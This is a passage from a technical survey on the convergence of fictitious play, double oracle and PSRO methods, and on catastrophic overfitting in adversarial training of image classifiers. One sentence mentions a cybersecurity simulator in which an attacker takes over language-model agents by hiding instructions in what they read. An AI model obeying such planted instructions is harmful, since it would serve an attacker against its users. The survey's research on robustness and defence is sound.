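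The conjecture stood for 55 years until *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted it with a simple game. Each player picks a number from 1 to n, and the attacker wins 1 if the numbers match. The attacker's best response is the number the defender has used most, and the defender's is the number the attacker has used least. Ties are common, and if the players break them in the worst way, the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$.

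With three numbers, the slow sequence starts when the attacker has used all three equally often. The attacker then repeats the defender's most frequent number, while the defender plays its other two numbers until it has used all three equally often. Next, both players use only those other two numbers, following a slow sequence for the two-number game, until the attacker has again used all three equally often. Each repetition adds the total gap built up in the two-number game to the total gap in the three-number game. The same construction extends the slow sequence from three numbers to four.

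Karlin's conjecture allowed any choice among tied responses, so this disproves it as stated. But ordinary programs don't break ties in whatever way makes convergence slowest. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated the same games with random tie-breaking, the results suggested the $t^{-1/2}$ rate. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, then proved that rate for the number-matching game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order. Their proof also covers games in which different matches have different positive payoffs, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of strategies. They thought the conjecture was probably true for every game if ties were broken this way.

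*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) added a second family of games in which fictitious play converges quickly. The strategies in these games form a ring in which each one beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest, and the size of a win may differ from pair to pair. The gap is at most of order $t^{-1/2}$ if both players start from the same strategy and use the same tie-breaking rule, whatever that rule is. The time-averaged strategies of gradient self-play with a large enough fixed step converge at the same rate from almost every shared starting strategy. So self-play can produce a good average in these games even without a penalty to stop the cycling.

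### Slow games without ties

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that fictitious play can converge slowly even without bad tie-breaking. Its game has ten strategies per player. Nine of them form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, with extra payoffs between the copies. Both players use the tenth only in the first round, which sets starting scores that prevent later ties. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, then moves to the next. While one copy is in use, the payoffs between copies change the scores in the other two, so each copy restarts with shorter runs than it had reached before. The gap shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$, although every response after the first round is exact and unique.

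Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no rate $t^{-c}$ with $c > 0$ holds for all games, even if the constant in front may depend on the game. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ strategies per player in which the gap shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after the first move. They found the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

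The construction turns a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ into a larger one with rate $t^{-1/(k+1)}$. In these games both players always make the same move, so the gap is twice the top score divided by t, and convergence is slow only if the top score keeps rising quickly. In rock-paper-scissors the rise slows as the runs lengthen. A phase is three consecutive runs, one for each move. In the version that Abernethy and colleagues start from, phase q lasts 9q + 18 rounds and raises the top score by 1. Early phases therefore raise the score faster than late ones, and in the larger game the players keep returning to earlier phases.

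The game for k = 3 does this in stages. Stage q has three parts:

1. The players go through phases q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes about 13.5q² rounds and raises the top score by q.
2. An extra strategy, whose score has stayed below the top score until now, overtakes it at the moment the last phase ends. The players use it once, which brings the first of six reset strategies to the top.
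3. The players use the reset strategies in turn, for a number of rounds that also grows as q². The first three lower the scores of rock, paper and scissors, and the other three raise them again. Afterwards, the differences between the three scores are what they should be at the start of phase q + 1, but all three scores are higher than before.

The next stage then begins at phase q + 1 instead of phase 2q. Only the relative scores return to an earlier state, because the players remember every past move. After q stages, the top score is of order q² and the number of rounds t is of order q³, so the gap is of order 1/q, or $t^{-1/3}$. The payoffs are fixed before play begins, and the players follow this schedule just by computing best responses.

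The payoffs are hard to choose because they must both restore the old scores during a reset and keep the reset strategies out of play until the reset is due. The game is symmetric, so the payoffs that let the reset strategies restore the old scores also determine how the old strategies change the reset scores. Abernethy and colleagues solve the equations for both requirements together and show that the enlarged game can be enlarged again. Going from k to k + 1 adds one strategy to mark the end of a stretch and 2(k + 1) reset strategies. With one more strategy for the first move, the games for k = 2, 3 and 4 have 4, 11 and 20 strategies.

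No one yet knows how slowly fictitious play can converge in the worst game of a given size. With n strategies, the exponent in this family is roughly 1/√n. Shapiro's bound allows an exponent as small as about 1/(2n), but no known game without ties comes close to that.

### From rates to rounds

If the gap were exactly $t^{-1/k}$, reaching a gap of g would take $(1/g)^k$ rounds:

| k | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Increase in rounds to halve the gap |
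|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 8 times |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 16 times |

If each round took one minute of training, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take a week at k = 2, almost two years at k = 3 and about 190 years at k = 4. A perfect oracle wouldn't shorten these times, since the calculation already assumes one.

The table sets the constant in front of the rate to 1, but the real constants can be very different. The formulas in Wang's proof imply a constant of about 0.37 when the payoffs that recur after the first round lie between −1 and 1. The leading term alone would then reach 0.01 after about 50,000 rounds, and the smaller terms raise the number of rounds needed above 100,000. That is several times as many as rock-paper-scissors needs, but far fewer than a million.

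After Abernethy and colleagues scale all payoffs in the 2026 games to lie between −1 and 1, the constant is 0.108 for k = 2, 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 3 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁶ for k = 4. The payoffs in these games differ enormously in size. In the explicit game for k = 3, the largest payoff belongs to the opening move and is about 400,000 times as large as any that recurs. After scaling, the top score barely changes at first, so the gap falls as 2/t and reaches 0.01 after about 200 rounds. For k = 4, the first stage alone lasts about 10⁶⁷ rounds, so no one running the game round by round would see the slow rate. The payoffs are this extreme partly because the proof uses conservative values, and games with less extreme payoffs may have the same rates.

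The theorem rules out a general guarantee of speed, but it doesn't show that fictitious play is slow in the games developers care about. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations of games with random payoffs also suggested the $t^{-1/2}$ rate, though no one has proved it for random games. Fictitious play converges quickly in number-matching games and rings under the conditions above, but there is no general test for whether it will do so in a given game. A payoff table built from trained attackers and defenders is neither random nor in one of these families.

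Even at the $t^{-1/2}$ rate, fictitious play can need a great many rounds. In three of Rudolph and colleagues' board games, exact fictitious play still had an exploitability between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 rounds. If exploitability fell as $t^{-1/2}$ from there, reaching 0.01 would take between about 50,000 and 430,000 rounds. That is feasible when software can compute a best response in a minute or so, but not when each one requires training a large network.

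These counts apply to fictitious play, not to every method that uses best responses. With exact attacks, a list of 20 defences and payoffs between 0 and 1, the earlier bound for multiplicative weights guarantees a defender with exploitability of at most 0.01 after about 15,000 rounds.

The gap can also be small long before the players find the equilibrium. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, the second of three strategies beats the first by 1, and the third beats both by a tiny amount, say one millionth. At equilibrium both players always use the third. If they start on the first, fictitious play switches to the second and stays there for about a million rounds, because the third gains on it slowly. But the gap is down to 0.01 after 200 rounds, since an opponent who switches to the third strategy gains almost nothing. A developer who wants a defender that is hard to exploit can ignore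 this delay.

### Faster variants

One way to speed up fictitious play is to count the opponent's latest move twice when choosing a response. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total regret of this "optimistic" version stays below a constant in games with two strategies per player, so the gap falls as $1/t$. With a constant of 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 rounds, instead of 10,000 at a rate of $1/\sqrt t$. The paper also proves that regret can still grow as $\sqrt t$ if the players take turns but don't count the latest move twice.

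*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) changes the step size instead. Ordinary fictitious play moves the average strategies a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the new best responses, whether or not this reduces the gap. A greedy version would choose the fraction between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest gap, but it can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start on rock, the first greedy step takes them both to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses. If the players choose paper, any further step increases the gap, so the greedy step is zero and the gap stays at 2/3.

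*Almost greedy* fictitious play requires every step to be at least some small δ. The forced step may increase the gap slightly, but it breaks the tie, so the next step can make progress. By the paper's theorem, the gap is of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, until it reaches a floor of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa}$. The number κ depends on the game and is based on the margin by which the best response beats the alternatives, divided by the gap.

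Markakis and Santorinaios couldn't bound κ. Their proof also needs the ratio to be at least κ at every point that training visits, but the paper defines κ as the largest value the ratio can take. Using the smallest value instead wouldn't give a useful bound, because close to a tie the margin can be almost zero while the gap is still large. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the 1/T rate than the theorem as it stands.

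In those experiments, the gap in random games with n strategies per player was about n/T for n = 50 and n = 500, until it approached the floor. Reaching a gap of 0.0001 in a 50-by-50 game took just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. Choosing each step requires trying up to about 50 values, but at that precision the reduction in rounds easily outweighed the extra work.

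The balance could be different with trained models. In a matrix game, one matrix-vector multiplication gives the value of every strategy at a trial step. If the oracle is a training run, measuring the gap at each trial step requires training two new best responses, so a single round could take dozens of extra runs.

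## How many strategies must double oracle add, and can it get worse on the way?

With an exact oracle, double oracle stops only at an equilibrium, and every round before the last adds at least one new strategy. It therefore takes at most m + n − 1 rounds in a game with m attacks and n defences.

This limit is too large to be useful in a game with many moves, because a strategy must specify a move for every situation. A player with two options in each of 20 situations has about a million strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that PSRO programs usually become strong in practice after tens or hundreds of rounds, but they also prove that some games with short descriptions take exponentially many rounds.

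### The bigger-number game

In the main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number scores 1, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. If the numbers are equal, both players score 0. A player who picks n − 1 never loses, and the only equilibrium is for both players to pick it.

Suppose both stores contain only 0. The best response is 1, which scores 2, while any larger number scores only 1. Once both players have added 1, they both play it in the restricted game because it beats 0, and the best response becomes 2. The highest number in the stores rises by one per round until it reaches n − 1. Until then, either player could gain 2 by switching to the next number, so the duality gap stays at 4, the largest value these payoffs allow, and then falls to 0 in a single round.

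Starting from random numbers doesn't help much. The higher of the two starting numbers averages about 2n/3, which leaves about n/3 rounds.

The game needs very few states even when n is huge. The players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. To compute the score, the game only has to track whether the numbers are equal so far and, if not, who is ahead and whether the final difference could still be one. That takes about three states per digit. With 20 digits there are roughly 60 states and just over a million numbers, and double oracle needs about 350,000 rounds from a random start. The number of rounds grows in proportion to $2^k$, where k is the number of digits.

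Tie-breaking doesn't affect this result, because every best response and every restricted equilibrium is unique. It also doesn't matter in a simpler game that Zhang and Sandholm describe, in which one player tries to guess the other's string of k binary digits. In that game, double oracle takes exponentially many rounds to reach an exact equilibrium, but only about 1/ε rounds to get within ε of one.

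Their other three lower bounds do need adversarial tie-breaking, meaning that the algorithm always makes whichever available choice prolongs the run most. One uses a version of the bigger-number game in which players observe the state and any win scores 1. Every higher number is then an equally good response, so the run is long only if the oracle always returns the next number up. An oracle that picked a higher number at random would get through a million numbers in about 15 rounds. The second bound covers zero-sum games in which each position can arise in only one way. It requires the worst choice of starting strategies, restricted equilibria and best responses, and it fails if double oracle adds only responses that raise the payoff by some minimum amount. The third is for a game that isn't zero-sum, and it requires the worst choice of starting strategies and restricted equilibria.

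### A round that doubles the gap

In the bigger-number game, the gap at least never rises. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which it does. The following payoffs to the attacker reproduce it:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attack 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Attack 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

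Both players start with their first strategy. The attacker could gain 1 by switching to attack 2, and the defender could gain 1 by switching to defence 2, so the gap is 2. Double oracle adds both responses. In the restricted game, each player's second strategy is now better than its first whatever the opponent does, so both play the second. But attack 3 earns 2 against defence 2, and attack 2 earns −2 against defence 3, so the gap rises to 4. One more round adds the third strategies and brings the gap to 0.

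Developers who run out of computation after the second round would have done better to stop after the first. In a larger game of the same kind, with ten strategies per player, the gap rises in every round except the last.

Anytime double oracle prevents such rises by changing how each player weights its stored strategies. The attacker chooses the mixture that does best against every defence in the game, including those not yet in the store:

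$$\max_{p \text{ over stored attacks}} \; \min_{\text{all } d} \; u(p,d)$$

The defender does the same with the roles reversed. Adding a strategy gives a player more mixtures to choose from, so the guaranteed payoff can't fall and the gap can't rise. In the example, each player puts weight 2/3 on its first strategy and 1/3 on its second, which gives a gap of 4/3.

The example also shows that training can get stuck when responses tie. Defences 2 and 3 are equally good against the attacker's new mixture, and defence 2 is already in the store. If the oracle returns defence 2, and the attacker's oracle also returns a strategy it already has, training stays at 4/3, even though adding the third strategies would have solved the game. McAleer and colleagues therefore require a new response whenever one is among those tied, but they acknowledge that reinforcement learning may have trouble finding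 it.

Computing the anytime mixture exactly requires considering every opponent in the full game. The neural version, anytime PSRO, trains one opposing network against the mixture while a low-regret algorithm adjusts the mixture's weights. If the opposing responses were exact and the weights within ε of optimal for each player, the gap could rise by at most 2ε per round. This bound isn't guaranteed in practice, because the network gets only a few updates before the weights change.

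In experiments, anytime PSRO's exploitability fell more smoothly than PSRO's. The largest difference appeared in a game with continuous actions, where PSRO took about 5 million training games to get back to the exploitability of its random starting strategy. Anytime PSRO's exploitability stayed lower than PSRO's throughout. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two methods performed about equally well, although anytime PSRO had fewer fluctuations. Keeping the best mixture PSRO has found so far also prevents exploitability from rising. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) report in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that this did only slightly worse than anytime PSRO.

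### Adding mixed strategies

Neither method reduces the number of pure strategies that an equilibrium needs. In a ring of 51 strategies where each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest, the only equilibrium plays all 51 equally often. A method that adds pure strategies must therefore add every one. This argument requires a ring with an odd number of strategies. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, illustrate the problem with a ring of six and state that all six are necessary, but three are enough, because playing every second strategy with probability 1/3 is also an equilibrium.

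One mixed strategy could replace the whole ring. Self-play PSRO tries to learn a useful one in each round by training three things together:

1. An opposing network learns to beat the player's current mixture.
2. A new strategy learns to beat that opposing network.
3. A low-regret algorithm adjusts the weights in the mixture, which already includes the new strategy.

The new strategy keeps changing because the opposing network does. At the end of the round, the player stores the average of all the strategy's versions, along with an ordinary best response. The new strategy learns from games that the other networks play anyway, so training it adds computation but no games.

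McAleer and colleagues found that self-play PSRO had much lower exploitability than PSRO and anytime PSRO in the early training rounds on Liar's Dice, a small Battleship game and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. In the repeated rock-paper-scissors game, the averaged strategies had much more weight than the ordinary best responses after five training rounds. Self-play PSRO still improved on the two older methods when it stored only the last version of each new strategy instead of the average, but by less.

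Self-play PSRO's advantage over anytime PSRO doesn't always last. Its changing strategy makes the weights harder to learn, and it tends to level off at a higher exploitability. The researchers suggest switching to anytime PSRO after some rounds, but have no rule for when to switch.

### Discovered strategies and the full game

In the bigger-number game, both players solve the restricted game perfectly in every round, and the full gap is still 4. The full gap is the sum of two parts:

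$$\text{gap} = \text{gap over stored strategies} + \text{extra gain from strategies outside the store}$$

Solving the restricted game reduces the first part to zero. Measuring the second part requires searching the full game, and the stopping certificate implies that this measurement is only as accurate as the oracle.

*Virtual Double Oracle* mainly improves the first part. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), who introduced it in *Virtual Double Oracle*, start from online double oracle, which resets all weights to be equal whenever a player adds a strategy. Their method gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning. This needs no replay of old games, because a strategy's total payoff over τ past rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average play. If $\bar q$ is the defender's average and η the learning rate, a new attack a gets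 a weight proportional to

$$e^{\eta\tau\, u(a,\bar q)}$$

If two stored strategies have weights 2 and 1, and the calculation gives the new strategy a weight of 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each strategy a probability of 1/3.

After T rounds with k stored strategies, the gap over those strategies is at most of order $\sqrt{k/T}$, compared with $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$ for online double oracle. The new bound assumes that payoffs are exact and that the penalty for adding strategies, measured by the weight given to the new ones, grows no faster than k. It doesn't limit the second part of the gap.

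A discounted version divides the exponent by a number β, so that history counts for less. Wang and colleagues compared the methods after 200 searches per player, with an exact oracle and with two weakened ones. One weakened oracle replaces the best response's action with a random one in about 10% of situations. The other finds an exact best response, but to a sample of ten opposing strategies instead of the opponent's full average. The table gives half the full gap of the average play, as a fraction of the game's largest payoff. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid simultaneously for prizes.

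| Game | Oracle | Online double oracle | Virtual | Discounted virtual | Plain double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | exact | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| | random actions | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.017 | not tested |
| | ten opponents | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.028 | not tested |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | exact | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| | random actions | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.155 | not tested |
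| | ten opponents | 0.227 | 0.307 | 0.193 | not tested |
| Liar's Dice, one five-sided die each | exact | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |
| | random actions | 0.320 | 0.415 | 0.262 | not tested |
| | ten opponents | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.865 | not tested |

With an exact oracle, keeping past information instead of resetting the weights helped in all three games. With either weakened oracle, the undiscounted version did worse than resetting the weights, probably because it relied too heavily on early, unreliable responses. The discounted version did best of the three, but the researchers chose β for each game after seeing the results. Plain double oracle, which solves each restricted game exactly, had the lowest exploitability in all six games of the full comparison with exact oracles. The new method therefore improves on online double oracle, but these results give no reason to prefer it to plain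 double oracle when solving the restricted game takes little compute.

*Global PSRO* concentrates on the second part of the gap. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* first proves that choosing which mixture to respond to using only the payoffs between stored strategies can be very inefficient. For any rule that does this and every N, there is a game with N strategies in which the rule either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding all N, even with an exact oracle. Yet some of these games have an equilibrium that uses a single strategy, and a rule with access to the full game could find it within three rounds.

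The method therefore selects responses by how much they would improve the set of stored strategies. In each round, a single network first learns responses to several mixtures of stored strategies, with most of the mixtures chosen at random. For each candidate response, the algorithm then estimates how exploitable the best available mixture would be if that response were added. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the response learned while testing that candidate.

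The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. After 153.6 million steps of play, the best mixture of Global PSRO's stored strategies had an estimated exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO and 0.191 for anytime PSRO. Global PSRO had reached 0.160 after a quarter of those steps. In the smaller games, choosing among the candidates at random removed much of Global PSRO's advantage.

These numbers are for the best mixture of the stored strategies, which developers would still have to find. They are estimates from a long but approximate search, so the true exploitability could be higher. Anytime PSRO led PSRO early on, with 0.404 against 0.579 after 19.2 million steps, but that lead had disappeared by the end.

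### Paying for the payoff table

PSRO also has to play games to fill in its payoff table. With t strategies on each side, adding one more to each creates 2t + 1 new pairs. In the neural Leduc experiments on anytime PSRO, each pair took 3,000 games and each best response took 100,000. Once each side has 33 strategies, filling in the new entries takes 201,000 games, slightly more than training the two new responses. The comparisons didn't count these games against PSRO. Anytime and self-play PSRO don't need the table, so counting the games would have made these newer methods look better.

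Many entries in the table hardly matter. If the estimated payoff of attack a against defence d is wrong by Δ(a,d), the attack's estimated payoff against the mixture q is wrong by

$$\sum_d q(d)\,\Delta(a,d)$$

An error involving a defence with no weight in q therefore doesn't affect the attack's estimated payoff against q. Suppose there are 14 strategies on each side and the equilibrium uses two of each. To check whether either player would gain by switching to another stored strategy, developers need only 14·2 + 14·2 − 4 = 52 of the 196 entries, though they don't know in advance which 52.

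Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use this to decide which pairs to simulate. Their method trains a model on the payoffs measured so far to predict the rest. It then simulates mainly pairs that appear in likely equilibria and have uncertain predicted payoffs, plus a few random pairs. The random pairs are necessary because the model may assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions for pairs unlike any in its training data.

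They ran PSRO for twelve rounds, while the stores grew from 3 to 14 strategies per side. In each round, the method could simulate only 5% of the table. The test games were small synthetic ones with 21 strategies per player, and weren't zero-sum. In the first, the model received informative descriptions of the strategies. The second was Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. Exploitability here is the larger of the two players' possible gains, as a fraction of the payoff range:

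| How the table was filled | First game | Colonel Blotto | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random pairs, no prediction model | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Every pair | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Minimum-regret-first search is an older method that looks for deviations from the most stable pair found so far. The 5% budget added up to about a third of the final table because simulations from earlier rounds were kept. The new method did about as well as simulating every pair in the first game, since the difference between 0.024 and 0.036 wasn't statistically significant. It did worse in Blotto, where the full game's equilibrium uses 12 strategies per player instead of two, so 82% of the entries matter, compared with 18% in the first game. About 62% of the improvement over random pairs came from the prediction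 model and the rest from choosing pairs more carefully.

Lanier and colleagues also tested the method on two cybersecurity simulators. In one of them, an attacker takes over language-model agents by hiding instructions in what they read. The method reached its lowest exploitability in that simulator after simulating one pair, but needed four when it chose pairs at random. These tests used fixed sets of six or seven strategies per side and measured exploitability only against strategies in the set, so even a perfect score would not show how much a strategy outside the set could gain.

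### A few strong responses or many weak ones?

The payoff table also limits how many more responses developers can get by training each one for less time. Suppose they have 10 million games in total and use 3,000 to evaluate each pair of strategies. If each response takes 100,000 games to train, they can run about 33 rounds. Cutting training to 10,000 games per response raises that to only about 54, because the table then uses most of the games. Without a table, the same cut would raise the number of rounds from 50 to 500.

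Some PSRO variants can shorten each round. *Pipeline PSRO* trains several responses in parallel, so later responses are already partly trained when the ones before them finish. *Efficient PSRO* adjusts the mixture against an opponent that can use any strategy, much as anytime PSRO does, so it doesn't need the payoff table. But both differ from ordinary PSRO in more than the amount of training per response, so comparing them with it doesn't show whether it's better to train each response longer or to add more responses.

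In theory, a stronger response isn't always more useful to add. In the original bigger-number game, the exact best response makes the least progress towards the equilibrium of any winning number. An oracle that returned a random winning number would usually score 1 instead of 2, but it would let double oracle finish in about 15 rounds instead of several hundred thousand.

Controlled experiments on this trade-off seem rare. The clearest evidence comes from Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, where longer training per response made PSRO worse at a fixed total budget. McAleer and colleagues varied the number of training games per round when they tuned self-play PSRO on Leduc poker, but they published only the setting they chose, about 800,000 games per round. They also compared settings after 35 rounds rather than at the same total budget, which favours longer training.

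The Virtual Double Oracle experiments with weakened oracles give some indirect evidence. When the oracle used with online double oracle acted randomly in about 10% of situations, exploitability rose from 0.172 to 0.208 in Goofspiel and barely changed in Liar's Dice. When the oracle responded to only ten sampled opponents, exploitability in Liar's Dice rose from 0.333 to 0.872. So developers may lose little by accepting responses with some errors, but much more by training each response against too few opponents. The experiments didn't measure how much computation either shortcut would save. The errors were random, as in Dinh and colleagues' poker experiments, so this is also a mild test.

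## Does training make a weak attack weaker? Evidence from image classifiers

In the experiments with weakened oracles, the researchers fixed the weakness in advance, but an image classifier can itself weaken the attack it trains against. Researchers can measure this well by running a much stronger attack on the same network at any point in training.

### One step, many steps and AutoAttack

Let r be the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. In symbols, FGSM changes an image x with label y to

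$$x' = x + r\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

PGD repeats this with a smaller step size s:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + s\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π keeps every pixel within r of its original value, and r is 8/255 in the experiments below unless stated otherwise. PGD-10 means ten PGD steps.

Each attack step takes one forward and backward pass through the network, and updating the weights takes another. One-step training therefore needs two passes per batch and ten-step training needs eleven, or 5.5 times as many. Measured time ratios vary around that figure. You and Lee trained a large network for 3.4 hours with a one-step method and 24.2 hours with ten-step PGD. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods on smaller networks under one protocol, and plain FGSM training took 33 minutes while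 multi-step PGD took 116.

AutoAttack, the usual stronger test, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and one searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the classifier gets it right and all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that the self-adjusting PGD first explores widely and then refines its search around the best attack found so far.

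*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that, for ImageNet networks trained to be robust, ordinary PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy measured with a set of attacks that takes much more computation. But the gap can be large for networks trained with one-step attacks. One method in Pan and Yao's comparison scored 51.5% on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack.

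### A collapse within 75 batches

Pan recorded a collapse from 45% to 0.5% accuracy under PGD-10 in one epoch. Such collapses are called catastrophic overfitting. Each epoch has about 383 batches, so recording accuracy once per epoch shows only a sudden drop. Pan therefore retrained the classifier and saved its weights every 100 batches, and every 25 batches for a closer look. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Most of the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

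Two checkpoints 100 batches apart show what changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. After the collapse, FGSM no longer moved images towards the places where PGD found mistakes. The network was in effect training on harmless images, which would explain why it got better at classifying unaltered ones.

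The attack weakened before the classifier became fragile. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only after that. None of the several once-per-epoch statistics Pan tried gave a reliable warning.

Under a slightly stronger attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network. A developer who used the three-step attack to check the FGSM results would have wrongly concluded that the classifier was becoming more robust.

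About 16% of the images that had been robust became fragile at least 100 batches before the median image did. From the start, the network had scored the correct class above the runner-up by a smaller margin on these images (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). Images became fragile in a similar order in a separately trained network (the rank correlation was 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

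### Why training doesn't undo the collapse

Alongside the current weights w, Pan kept a running average $\bar w$. After each batch, the new average is 99.95% of the old one plus 0.05% of the current weights. The network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$w(\lambda) = \bar w + \lambda\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

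FGSM was recomputed at each point. Along the lines drawn after the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69–77%, mostly after λ = 0.6.

A gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights along a direction v by an amount proportional to

$$-\eta\,\nabla_w L \cdot v$$

If the loss is almost flat along v, this number is close to zero. Random differences between batches can then move the weights along v, and training barely pushes them back, even after robustness has disappeared. The collapsed network didn't have a lower training loss than the averaged one. So a defender can lose robustness through this drift, even without the gain from a larger oracle error that the second view describes.

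The 7.5% change in the loss may be larger than it looks. The benchmark's protocol uses smoothed labels, which set the target probability for the correct class to roughly 60% instead of 100%. With ten classes, the loss then can't fall below about 1.5, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measurement includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change covers roughly a sixth of the range between those two values.

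Pan's explanation of why the average survives is also incomplete. Averaging cancels out random fluctuations around a fixed point, but a random walk doesn't stay around a fixed point, so its average wanders too. A simpler explanation is delay. The running average mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs, so it would collapse later than the current weights. Pan checked 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark. In four of them, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, which is consistent with delay. In the other seven, they never collapsed within the 100 epochs of training, which delay alone doesn't explain.

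### Rival explanations and remedies

Pan's measurements show how a collapse can go uncorrected, but not why FGSM fails in the first place. One explanation is that FGSM's single step is too long. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed classifier with FGSM steps of different lengths. The classifier's accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but much lower for 2/255 in the same direction. It had learned to classify the points that the training attack reached, but not the points between those and the original images.

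Their remedy estimates where the loss peaks along the attack direction. Suppose the loss initially rises at a rate of 1 and, after a step of 0.02, at a rate of 0.5. If the rate keeps falling steadily, it reaches zero at 0.04, and any longer step overshoots. In general, if c is the second rate divided by the first, the best step is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{0.02}{1-c}$$

up to a maximum of 2r. The second rate requires no extra pass, because the weight update already sends gradients back through the attacked image. *SORA* averages c over past batches and applies the result to the next one. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between 0 and α\*. The formula is only a rough guide in practice, since the steps used to measure c aren't all 0.02 long.

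On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the method reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for FGSM and 1.9% for N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before the step. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the method reached 18.6%, compared with 0.0% for FGSM and 15.5% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it used the longest permitted step almost throughout, so there was little overshooting to correct.

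Teymourian and colleagues credit both the adjusted length and the random variation of the steps, but their tests support the first much more strongly. Removing the adjusted length reduced PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation reduced it only to 45.4%.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trace the failure to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. For an image with d pixel values and gradient g, they measure the spread of the gradient by

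$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\angle\big(g,\operatorname{sign} g\big) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

The first norm is the sum of the absolute values in g, and the second is the ordinary length of g. PR₁ is roughly the number of pixel values with large gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If 30 of them have equally large gradients and the rest are close to zero, PR₁ is about 30 and the cosine is about 0.1. FGSM still moves all 3,072 values by the full amount, so most of its change is to values whose gradients are close to zero. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, PR₁ dropped sharply when the collapse began.

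Their remedy moves a pixel value less if its gradient is small:

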